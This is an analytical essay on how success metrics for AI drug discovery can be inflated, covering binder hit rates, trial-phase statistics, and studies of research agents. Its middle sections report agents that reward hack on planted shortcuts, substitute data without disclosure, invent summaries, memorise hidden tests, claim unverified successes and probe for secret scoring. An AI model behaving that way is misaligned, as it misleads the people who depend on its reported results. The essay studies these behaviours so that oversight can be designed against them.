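Anthropic's announced range of 22% to 35% excludes the last row, though the total of 354 includes it. That row covers only two targets and includes 30 extra designs that people selected by a fixed rule after the session ended. In separate sessions on the same two targets, Mythos Preview had 14 hits from 60 designs. Its higher overall rate in separate sessions may reflect closer attention to each target, or simply 2.8 times as much computing per target.

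Excluding mature GDF-8 looks fair, because tests against a target that clumps can't show whether a design works. If Anthropic had counted the designs for that target as failures, the overall hit rate would have been 24.6%. The difference is small here, but a team allowed to drop targets after seeing the data could inflate its hit rate much more.

Anthropic compares its hit rates with a "typical" 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database that mixes many teams and targets. A better comparison is with the open design competitions that Adaptyv had run on six of the same targets. Claude's designs bound more often than the competition entries on four of those targets and about as often on the other two. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Claude's best design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner when Adaptyv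 measured both on the same plate. But the agents had results from four of the competitions in their reading material, an advantage most entrants lacked.

Claude ranked its designs mainly by computed scores of how confidently structure-prediction programs placed each one on its target. In the three large campaigns, 49% of top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs, so the scores helped to choose among designs for the same target. They were much worse at predicting which targets would fail. Designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, had a median score of about 0.7, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor, but none of the 90 MBP designs bound, while 54 of the 90 VEGF-A designs did. Among the designs that bound, scores correlated only weakly with binding strength (0.16).

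### Why OpenAI's 11% is a different measurement

In November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory results for its own models in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 designed small binding proteins for five targets, and the company Onava tested 322 of them. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one binder for each target.

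The difference in hit rates does not show that Claude is two or three times better at protein design, partly because the models did different jobs. Claude operated specialist programs that generate protein structures. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes itself by reasoning and writing general-purpose code, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Anthropic's rate mostly reflects how well an agent manages good tools, while OpenAI's reflects how well a general model can replace one of them.

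The targets differed too. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 OpenAI binders for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Anthropic's set included the last four targets but not IL-17A, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's binders. On IL-7Rα, 49 of Claude's 90 designs bound, so Claude's approach probably worked better on that target. But different laboratories measured binding, each with its own procedure for deciding what counted. A proper comparison would need one laboratory, one threshold and the same number of designs for each target.

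The type of task can change the hit rate even more than the choice of model. OpenAI also had its models redesign the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, which already provided a suitable framework, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. At the research institute Biohub, a single design system achieved hit rates of 36–88% for minibinders and 15–29% for antibody-derived formats, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

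### Raising a hit rate without better science

Anthropic released the result for every design, so readers can see how much the hit rate depends on the method of counting. The table uses the dissociation constant, which is the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, in nanomolar (nM). A lower value means tighter binding.

| How to raise the rate | What it does to Anthropic's figures | Check |
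|---|---|---|
| Choose easier targets | 65% on the three best targets, 2% on the three worst | Outsiders fix the targets in advance |
| Loosen the threshold | 27% for any accepted signal, 15% below 100 nM, 7% below 10 nM | A threshold stated before testing |
| Submit near-duplicates | 8% of designs against TNFα, but 4% of distinct backbones | A novelty filter, and a count of distinct designs |
| Report the best arm | 35% for the best campaign, 27% for all | Results from every arm |
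| Read unclear signals generously | 25% by Adaptyv's classification, 27% by Anthropic's combined one | A blinded outside laboratory |

The choice of target matters most. Anthropic chose its own targets, but it drew mainly on public benchmarks and included all of Adaptyv's standard set, which limited its ability to pick easy ones. It added two newer targets so that the agents could not rely on published successes, and 15 of the 90 designs for those two targets (17%) bound. It would be stricter to have outsiders choose the targets once the agent is fixed, as blind community challenges do.

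A pooled hit rate also discourages an agent from attempting hard targets. TNFα is a signalling protein behind several inflammatory diseases, and multiple design efforts had reported no binders to it. Claude's 12 binders in 150 designs may therefore be worth more than its 72 in 90 against TREM2, an easier target. An agent scored on its overall hit rate could raise its score by abandoning TNFα and submitting more TREM2 designs. Scoring each target separately, relative to other teams' results on it, would remove that incentive.

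Anthropic used a lenient threshold, counting any convincing signal that grew with concentration as a hit, and the laboratories tested concentrations up to 1,000 nM. Anthropic defines a high-affinity binder as one with a dissociation constant below 10 nM, and only 90 designs met that standard. Publishing the affinities lets readers apply whatever threshold suits their purpose. A funder that pays for results can't choose its threshold later, so it should write one into the contract.

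Once an agent knows of a binder, from an earlier round or from the literature, it can reliably inflate its hit rate by submitting near-duplicates. Without that knowledge, submitting 30 variants of one design doesn't raise the expected rate and mostly makes the result more extreme, with nearly all of them working or nearly all failing. A novelty filter screens out copies from the literature, and Claude's protocol included one. When Shanehsazzadeh later searched the public archive of protein structures, 98% of the designs had no close match. The filter doesn't stop an agent from repeating its own work, so the number of distinct designs also matters. All eight TNFα binders from one campaign were variants of a single backbone, the underlying shape of the protein. Across all targets, counting only the best-ranked sequence for each backbone gives 200 binders from 809, or 25%, so repetition explains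 little of Anthropic's overall result.

Reporting every arm only works if someone outside the team knows how many arms there were. A laboratory that tests all the designs has this information, and a funder could ask it for the totals directly. Outside testing also helps with classifying unclear signals, although Anthropic did part of that itself. It derived its own labels from Twist's raw data and wrote the rule for combining the two laboratories' results after both had reported. The effect was small, since Adaptyv alone had classified 336 designs as binders, but fixing the rule beforehand would have been better. BoltzGen, a protein-design model from MIT, had broader outside testing. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*, several academic and industry laboratories tested its designs against varied and novel targets.

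A hit rate can pass all of these checks and still measure only binding. A protein may bind its target tightly without changing what the target does. Anthropic's laboratories did not test any of the 354 binders for activity, and the company notes that minibinders are not a standard type of drug. Biohub did test the activity of its designs against PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to switch off immune cells. In laboratory tests, the designs blocked PD-L1 and restored signalling in T cells, the effect that approved drugs against the same pathway rely on.

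## Agents that run the experiment and also report the result

In Anthropic's binder campaigns, outside laboratories measured the binding, so the agents could not affect the readings. Robin, by contrast, used one of its own agents to analyse the data, and that agent found a much larger effect for ripasudil than a person did from the same readings. Nothing suggests that the agent cheated, but a metric taken from an agent's own report depends on which data the agent chose to use, how it analysed them, when it stopped and how it worded the outcome. Having someone else apply a fixed test takes these choices away from the agent.

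### How much the choices can change

Suppose an agent searches blood samples from a trial for a biomarker, a measurable substance that predicts which patients will respond to the drug. It tests 100 candidates, all of them useless, at the 5% level, meaning that each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. On average, five will. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

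$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994.$$

The best result of the 100 tests will typically have a p-value of about 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong in only 0.7% of single tests. A reader who hears only about that test will probably believe the result, but would discount it if they knew about the other 99.

There are two standard remedies. The agent can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005 and brings the chance of any false finding just below 5%. Or it can retest the five apparent successes on new patients, which leaves 0.25 false findings on average. Retesting is safer when the agent does the counting, because dividing the threshold works only if the count of tests is honest.

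Stopping early has a similar effect. If an agent checks a useless drug after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false finding is about 14%, even though each check uses the 5% level.

Repeated analyses of the same data inflate errors less than separate tests do, because their results largely agree. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured this with eleven language models. They took records from real databases and randomly assigned a "treatment" that had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis, seeing the estimated effect each time. The analysis it reported showed a false effect in 11.1% of experiments, whereas ten independent tests would have produced at least one in 40%. The models' first analyses, made before they saw any results, showed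 one in 7.5%, so revising added less than four percentage points.

An agent biased toward one answer can do more damage. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and each produced the result it was told to find. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006), while the second found almost no change (p = 0.86).

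These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which just includes the first agent's estimate. So the second agent got its null result partly by using a less precise analysis. This is a particular concern with side effects, where a drug's developers hope to find "no significant difference".

An agent's stated conclusions can change even when its estimates barely do. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each ran twenty analyses of whether immigration lowers public support for social policy. Some prompts told them to pick the defensible result closest to that hypothesis. With those prompts, the share of estimates that significantly supported it rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, differences that could be due to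 chance. But Claude Code's stated conclusions reversed, so a metric based on them would have changed far more than one based on its estimates.

Numbers in a report can also come from the wrong experiment. On a public benchmark of open research problems, a language-model judge passed only 21 of 135 agent-written papers for integrity. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The pass rate is uncertain, since a second judge passed twice as many as the first in a sample of 30 papers.

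### Two AI scientists and an invented puzzle

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. The researchers invented a new task because the underlying language models might have seen the answers to a familiar one in training. Each system had to build a program that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers controlled the rule and the errors in the data, so they knew how well an honest method could do.

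The researchers tested for four pitfalls, starting with the choice of data. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. The datasets had disguised names and were listed in random order, each with the best previous score on it. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the previous scores and 18% when the researchers hid them. Neither system picked datasets because its own method did well on them.

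To detect peeking at the test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers, so that a method that didn't peek could score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no peeking, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those four, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not always say so. Agent Laboratory made such a substitution in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. In one of them, it logged faster prototyping as the reason. This looks more like corner-cutting than fraud, but it would still have misled readers of the papers.

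The test for metric misuse offered two equally valid accuracy measures and corrupted the data so that one looked better. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately reported the one that looked better. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used something else.

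The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Each uses a language model to pick the best of several finished experiments. The researchers gave this model five candidates, then swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. The swap should not have affected the choice, because test data are meant only for one final check. But The AI Scientist v2 went from picking the original favourite 82% of the time to 31.5%, and from never picking the weakest candidate to picking it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory went from picking the favourite 78.5% of the time to 43.5%. A score used to pick the winner tends to be too high, which is regressional Goodhart again.

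To test whether a reader could have noticed the faults, the researchers asked another language model to look for them in 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them faulty. Given only the paper, the model was 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code too, it was 74% accurate, catching 78% of the faulty projects but also flagging 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, it would flag about 35 of every 100, and only eight of those would be faulty. The model is therefore useful for choosing which projects a person should check, but not for deciding which are faulty. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, and faults that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

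### How often newer agents take a shortcut

Both systems ran on models that are now old. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent agents on small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. Each agent could repeatedly score its work on a public test set. The shortcut improved that score but did not help on a hidden set, so a large gap between the two scores showed that the agent had used it.

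In one task, the training and public test data included records from the same sources, such as people or devices, so an agent could look up a source's past values instead of predicting new ones. In another, the public test set contained near-copies of training records. In the third, the answers were random, so the only honest result to report was that there was nothing to find.

Two language models judged that 57% of about 1,260 runs involved reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Half of the runs included a rule that warned against such shortcuts.

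| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 21% |

On average the rule cut the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 47%.

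The rates without the rule need careful interpretation because the instructions stated that "the goal is simple" and defined it as the lowest possible error on the public test. An agent that exploited the repeated sources was arguably following its instructions, and whoever wrote the goal shares the blame. The runs with the rule are harder to excuse. Six of the seven agents also showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs where they used it, though they often described it as a successful strategy.

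In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. In one setting, which they class as coding, an agent must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format. Some models invented a summary. In a non-coding setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Later Claude models had the highest rates in *BAITBENCH*, so a low rate in one set of tasks is poor evidence of a low rate in another.

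The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training involves code.

When the instructions allowed agents to skip an impossible task, invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which was at 7%. Telling models not to use a specific exploit reduced gaming for nearly all of them, but in real work nobody can list every exploit in advance.

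### What carries over to a biology laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and machine learning, and none of the experiments involved cells or animals, so the rates shouldn't be applied to drug discovery. The 57% figure comes from tasks with a planted shortcut and a score that agents could check as often as they liked. In a wet laboratory, each new score uses reagents and takes days of work, so an agent cannot try a thousand versions of an assay overnight. A person or robot also usually handles the samples.

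An agent can try a thousand analyses of one assay, though, so that part of the problem is almost unchanged. The arithmetic of the 100 biomarkers is the same whoever runs the tests. The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* have close equivalents in drug discovery, such as several tissue samples from one patient, or near-identical molecules in both the training and test data. Hacking was more common with 100 records (71%) than with 100,000 (48%), and biological datasets are often small.

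Fa and Culjak point out that a programmer can run a program and see it fail, so each attempt rules something out. In biology, more analysis of a fixed dataset mostly adds plausible explanations, and only a new experiment can eliminate them. *BAITBENCH* could expose false gains because it had a hidden test with known answers, but a laboratory studying a new mechanism has no such answers until someone runs the next experiment.

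### Separating the experimenter from the scorer

The agent should fix its analysis before the data exist. For an assay like Robin's, this means writing down which wells count, how to correct for background, which comparison decides the result and when the experiment ends. Human researchers do this through preregistration, a public commitment to a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that the usual form of preregistration gives little protection when someone can run a model, look at the result and immediately revise the analysis. If the data already exist, someone else should hold them until the agent has submitted its plan.

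This needn't stop an agent from learning as it goes. He and colleagues released data in batches and required the model to commit to an analysis of each batch before seeing the data, so the results could change only how it analyzed later batches. False effects fell from 11.1% to 6.8%, about the same as with no search. When the effect was real, the confidence intervals were also 17–19% narrower than with the usual safe method, which sets some data aside for the search. A screening laboratory that assigns treatments to wells at random could do the same plate by plate.

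The agent also shouldn't be able to reach the scorer or the test data. In *BAITBENCH* the agent could open the file containing the test answers and was only told not to use them. Luo and colleagues' systems passed test scores to the model that chose what to report. Hidden tests can catch failures that visible ones miss. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Some of the gap must be ordinary bugs, which *SpecBench* also counts as reward hacking. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Keeping the scoring secret isn't enough by itself, because agents may try to discover it, as METR's *Brief independent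 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in an OpenAI evaluation. In a laboratory, a colleague can code the samples so that the agent doesn't know which wells received the drug, and release the code only after the agent has submitted its analysis.

Full logs, including those of failed runs, make the remaining choices visible. The instruments and computers should write them automatically, because an agent that keeps its own record also chooses what goes into it. How the logs are organised also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research agents and inflated half of them. Auditing agents checked the claims more accurately with the structured records from its own system than with the other agents' notebooks and logs, though the developer was testing its own product.

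A log should also link every reported number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that just searching an agent's files for a number accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers. Their stricter program also checks the context, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so an uncertified number needs checking but isn't necessarily wrong.

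Finally, someone else should recompute the result from the raw readings, preferably with different software. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none was verified. The gap between claimed and verified successes closed once the system required verification before accepting a claim. Recomputing takes much less work than the experiment, and it revealed the discrepancy over ripasudil. It cannot detect contaminated cells or a mislabelled bottle, which would mislead every analyst equally. Another laboratory has to repeat the experiment to catch those errors. Until one does, the metric should use the recomputed figure, which for ripasudil would be the human scientist's 1.75-fold rise.

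## Counting candidates, months saved and trial phases passed

When a molecule has done well enough in the laboratory, its developers may name it a candidate and prepare it for human trials. AI drug companies have no approved medicines, so they report how many candidates they have, how quickly they found them and how many trial phases the candidates have passed. The pharmaceutical industry has already tried using the number of candidates as a target, and AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, published an unusually frank account of the result.

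### How AstraZeneca's teams met their targets

AstraZeneca's scientists reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company had judged research teams by the number of compounds they had in active testing. Teams therefore had a reason to advance any compound that met the minimum standard of evidence.

Back-up molecules show how this worked. A team keeps a back-up in case the lead compound fails, so it is useful only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Many of AstraZeneca's back-ups were small modifications of the lead. In one project, all seven failed because of the same toxicity finding. If seven candidates each have a 10% chance of success and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If they all share one flaw, that chance stays near 10%, even though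 the number of candidates is the same.

Unusually many of AstraZeneca's compounds passed phase 1, and a disproportionate number then failed in phase 2. In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug wasn't effective enough, the team said it had lacked clear data linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Some of that may be hindsight, since teams whose drugs failed have good reason to remember having doubts. But the pattern is what one would expect if teams put compounds forward to meet a quota. Menelas Pangalos, who later ran the company's research, told BiotechDispatch in *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it* that the focus on quantity "wasn't unique to AstraZeneca".

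An AI agent could inflate such a count much more cheaply. In an essay on the economics of AI drug discovery, Santoro (2026) cites Insilico Medicine's report that it went from choosing a target to a finished candidate for about $2.6 million. An average phase 2 trial costs about $13 million, so a company could produce five candidates for the price of one such trial. Rewarding an agent for each candidate would encourage the same near-duplicates that can inflate a hit rate, and each one that entered trials would cost far more to rule out than to make.

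### The five Rs, and a rise from 4% to 19%

AstraZeneca changed its strategy in 2011. Its teams now had to justify each project under five headings:

- Right target: is there good evidence that acting on it will change the disease?
- Right tissue: does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work?
- Right safety: is there a sufficient margin between a useful dose and a harmful one?
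- Right patient: which people are most likely to respond?
- Right commercial potential: will the drug offer something that doctors and payers want?

The company added a sixth, the right culture, which meant rewarding teams for finding out the truth about a project, even if that ended the project.

In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that 19% of its candidates succeeded from nomination to the end of phase 3 in 2012–2016, up from 4% in 2005–2010. An early sign of this improvement was that the phase 2 success rate rose while the phase 1 rate fell from what Krol describes as an inflated level. A manager watching only phase 1 would have thought the reform was failing.

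The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) points out that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, dose modelling, biomarkers, choice of patients and safety testing at the same time, so the figures can't show which change mattered, or how much came from dropping the volume target. AstraZeneca also began the reform after an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. The people who reported the improvement were employees and shareholders. The later window is too short to follow most drugs from nomination to the end of phase 3, so the 19% presumably comes from multiplying the success rates of separate stages.

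A success rate can also mislead in the opposite direction from a count, because a team can raise it by attempting only what is already known to work. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that AstraZeneca's data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. The rate also doesn't measure output. At 19%, a company needs about a fifth as many candidates to get the same number of drugs through phase 3, which saves a lot of money. But if it cuts its candidates by more than that, fewer drugs will reach patients. Anyone who judges an agent by its success rate should also check how many drugs succeeded and how new their targets were.

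### Where the 80–90% figure comes from

AI companies and their investors often say that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs pass phase 1. The figure comes from a 2024 paper by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga's team searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Only 24 had a phase 1 result, and 21 of those succeeded. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded.

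These rates are imprecise because they come from so few drugs. The 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 96% for 21 of 24, and 17% to 69% for four of ten. Whether the rates are good also depends on which ordinary drugs they are compared with. The investment-data firm PitchBook, whose analysis appears in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, uses a lower phase 2 baseline than BCG, and the general figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) differ from both.

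| Group | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 count | 88% | 40% |
| Ordinary drugs, BCG's baseline | About 50% | About 40% |
| Ordinary drugs, PitchBook's baseline | 40–65% | 29% |
| Ordinary drugs, Norstella, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% |
| Ordinary drugs, FDA's general figures | About 70% | About 33% |

BCG concluded that AI drugs did no better than usual in phase 2, while PitchBook concluded that the same 40% success rate beat the industry average. Ten trials are too few to settle this, because ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. The phase 1 advantage is harder to attribute to luck, because the bottom of its interval is above every baseline except the FDA's 70%, which falls inside the interval.

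The phase 1 result could still have several explanations. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) interprets it as a sign that AI methods produce molecules with good drug-like properties, since phase 1 chiefly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps. That is plausible and would be a real gain. But the companies may also have chosen easier problems. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier BCG analysis by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that more than 60% of the targets AI companies disclosed were enzymes such as kinases, which chemists know well how to drug, though only about a quarter of programmes disclosed enough detail to classify. The easiest way to pass phase 1 is with a molecule that has no effect, because it is unlikely to cause harm. AstraZeneca's record also shows that a high phase 1 rate can accompany weak candidates.

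How failures are classified matters too, because one drug changes the phase 1 rate by four percentage points and the phase 2 rate by ten. Among drugs that their makers promoted as AI-designed, DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first to enter human trials. Its developer, Sumitomo, dropped it after phase 1. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes the explanation that it "failed to meet the study's criteria". *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025) describes its safety profile as favourable and notes that companies often stop such drugs for commercial reasons. An analyst could therefore either count it as a failure or leave it out.

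REC-994, which Recursion developed for malformed blood vessels in the brain, is even harder to classify. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a mid-stage trial found the drug safe but gave little evidence that it worked. IntuitionLabs describes an encouraging signal in the same trial, with lesions shrinking in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion then discontinued the drug while streamlining its pipeline. The result could count as a pass on safety, a failure on efficacy or a business decision, and Recursion has an interest in which label people use. A fair comparison has to treat business-driven discontinuations the same way for AI drugs and ordinary ones, and it is safest to report the rate both with and without them.

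BCG sells advice to drug companies, and its own notice of Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* is optimistic about what AI could still do in phases 2 and 3. This is a reason to check the method, though the paper's phase 2 finding is hardly favorable to the industry. A more serious weakness is that many of the outcomes came from company announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out, and companies announce good results more readily than bad ones. Repetition of the figure elsewhere adds no evidence. PitchBook's rates match BCG's and are also based on ten completed trials, so they probably describe the same drugs.

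Santoro reports BCG's estimate that AI could raise a drug's chance of reaching the market from 5–10% to 9–18%. This assumes that AI drugs will pass phase 3 at the usual rate, which nobody has yet observed. Combining the AI rates for the first two phases with Norstella's rates for phase 3 and regulatory review gives

$$0.875 \times 0.40 \times 0.55 \times 0.92 = 0.177,$$

or about 18%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary drugs. But the interval for phase 2 alone stretches this result from about 7% to 30%, so the data are consistent with almost no improvement.

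Haque, Sai-Palm and their co-workers presented a newer count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, it included 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies in human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. These figures aren't success rates, because a completed trial may have gone badly. The older count had ten drugs through phase 2, and that number can't fall over time, so the two teams must have counted differently.

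### What counts as "AI-discovered"

No regulator defines "AI-discovered drug". BCG's count included vaccines, as well as drugs for which AI had found the target, designed the molecule or suggested a new use for an existing compound. US trial registers don't record whether AI was involved, so every count depends on what companies say about their own use of AI and on what the person counting accepts.

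Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, shows how much this decision can matter. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation that was already a known drug target. The biotechnology company Nimbus found the molecule, which the Japanese drug company Takeda now owns. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reported in 2023 that AI's backers were citing the drug as a success that used AI "to a degree", although its makers did not brand it that way. Nimbus's head of research still rejects the label. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes him as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

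If regulators approve zasocitinib, the number of approved AI-discovered drugs will be one or zero, depending only on how "AI-discovered" is defined. Companies can also distort success rates by applying the label after they know a trial's result. Suppose ten more drugs had used some machine learning and three of them passed phase 2, close to the ordinary rate. If the companies behind those three now call them AI-discovered and the companies behind the other seven don't, BCG's four successes from ten become seven from 13, and the rate rises from 40% to 54%. Including all ten extra drugs would give seven from 20, or 35%.

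Applying the label "AI-discovered" loosely but consistently would mean counting failures too. MedCity News (2023) used it for a Sumitomo schizophrenia drug when it reported that the drug had failed in phase 3, which Sumitomo blamed on a strong placebo response. Yet Santoro writes in 2026 that the first AI-designed drugs are only now reaching phase 3. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should probably also count Sumitomo's drug as a failure.

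Loose labels can also make the field appear to grow faster than it does. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that AI-designed programmes in trials rose from about two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026. BCG's 2024 paper had already found 75 compounds, so part of that growth may come from relabelling. A funder can avoid most of these problems by requiring each company to state, before the first human dose, which steps AI performed and what people did. The company could not then add the AI label to a success or remove it from a failure.

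### Where the drugs stand at the end of 2026

No AI-discovered drug has FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's list, last checked on 18 November 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, if it counts as AI-discovered. The FDA is giving it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports.

The next candidates have a stronger claim to the label but are much further from a decision. Insilico credits AI with both the target and the molecule of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Rentosertib showed promising lung-function results in a small trial, and the first patient in its phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. That trial should have results in about October 2029. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an asthma antibody called GB-0895, expects results from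 two phase 3 trials in late 2028 or early 2029. Santoro predicted that the first group of AI drugs would face its decisive test by the end of 2026, which was at least about two years too early for these two.

Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks because it never got past an early-stage trial. The drug should have lowered a blood marker of nerve damage, but IntuitionLabs reports that the marker rose. The trial was a phase 1b, an early trial that also looks for signs of effect, so an efficacy failure, which usually appears in phase 2, would count against Verge's phase 1 record. A company that labeled the same trial phase 2 would have a better phase 1 record with the same drug.

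BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a phase 2a trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger stopped its cancer drug SGR-2921 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment. Most drugs fail, so these cases don't show that AI-discovered drugs are worse than others, but they do show why a claim that a drug passed its trial should name the endpoint. BEN-2293 passed only on safety, and an agent rewarded for meeting a trial's main goal would have an incentive to propose safety as that goal.

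### Starting the clock late and stopping it early

AI drug companies advertise speed more than any other achievement. Most of their figures cover only part of a drug's development, and each company chooses which part. The claims below come from IntuitionLabs and Santoro.

| Drug or group | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Start of exploratory research | End of exploratory research | Under 12 months |
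| REC-1245, a Recursion cancer drug | Biological discovery | Choice of candidate | 18 months |
| Rentosertib | Choice of target | Candidate ready for safety tests | About 18 months |
| Rentosertib | Discovery of target | Phase 1 | Under 30 months |
| 63 AI companies | Founding of the company | First phase 1 trial | 6.5 years (median) |

All of these figures can be accurate at once. The last row includes the years spent building a company and its software, which are reasonable to count toward a firm's first drug but unfair to count toward its tenth. DSP-1181 has the shortest time in the table, compared with an industry norm of about 4.5 years for the same stage, but it was abandoned two years after entering trials.

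A goal of producing a "trial-ready" drug in 100 days would be especially easy to game. The team could start the clock after choosing the target, obtaining the protein's structure and building the assay, which may be most of the work. It could stop the clock when it picked a molecule, before testing the drug's safety in animals or working out how to manufacture it. It could also report only the programmes that finished, which would shorten the average time because slow programmes are more likely to be abandoned.

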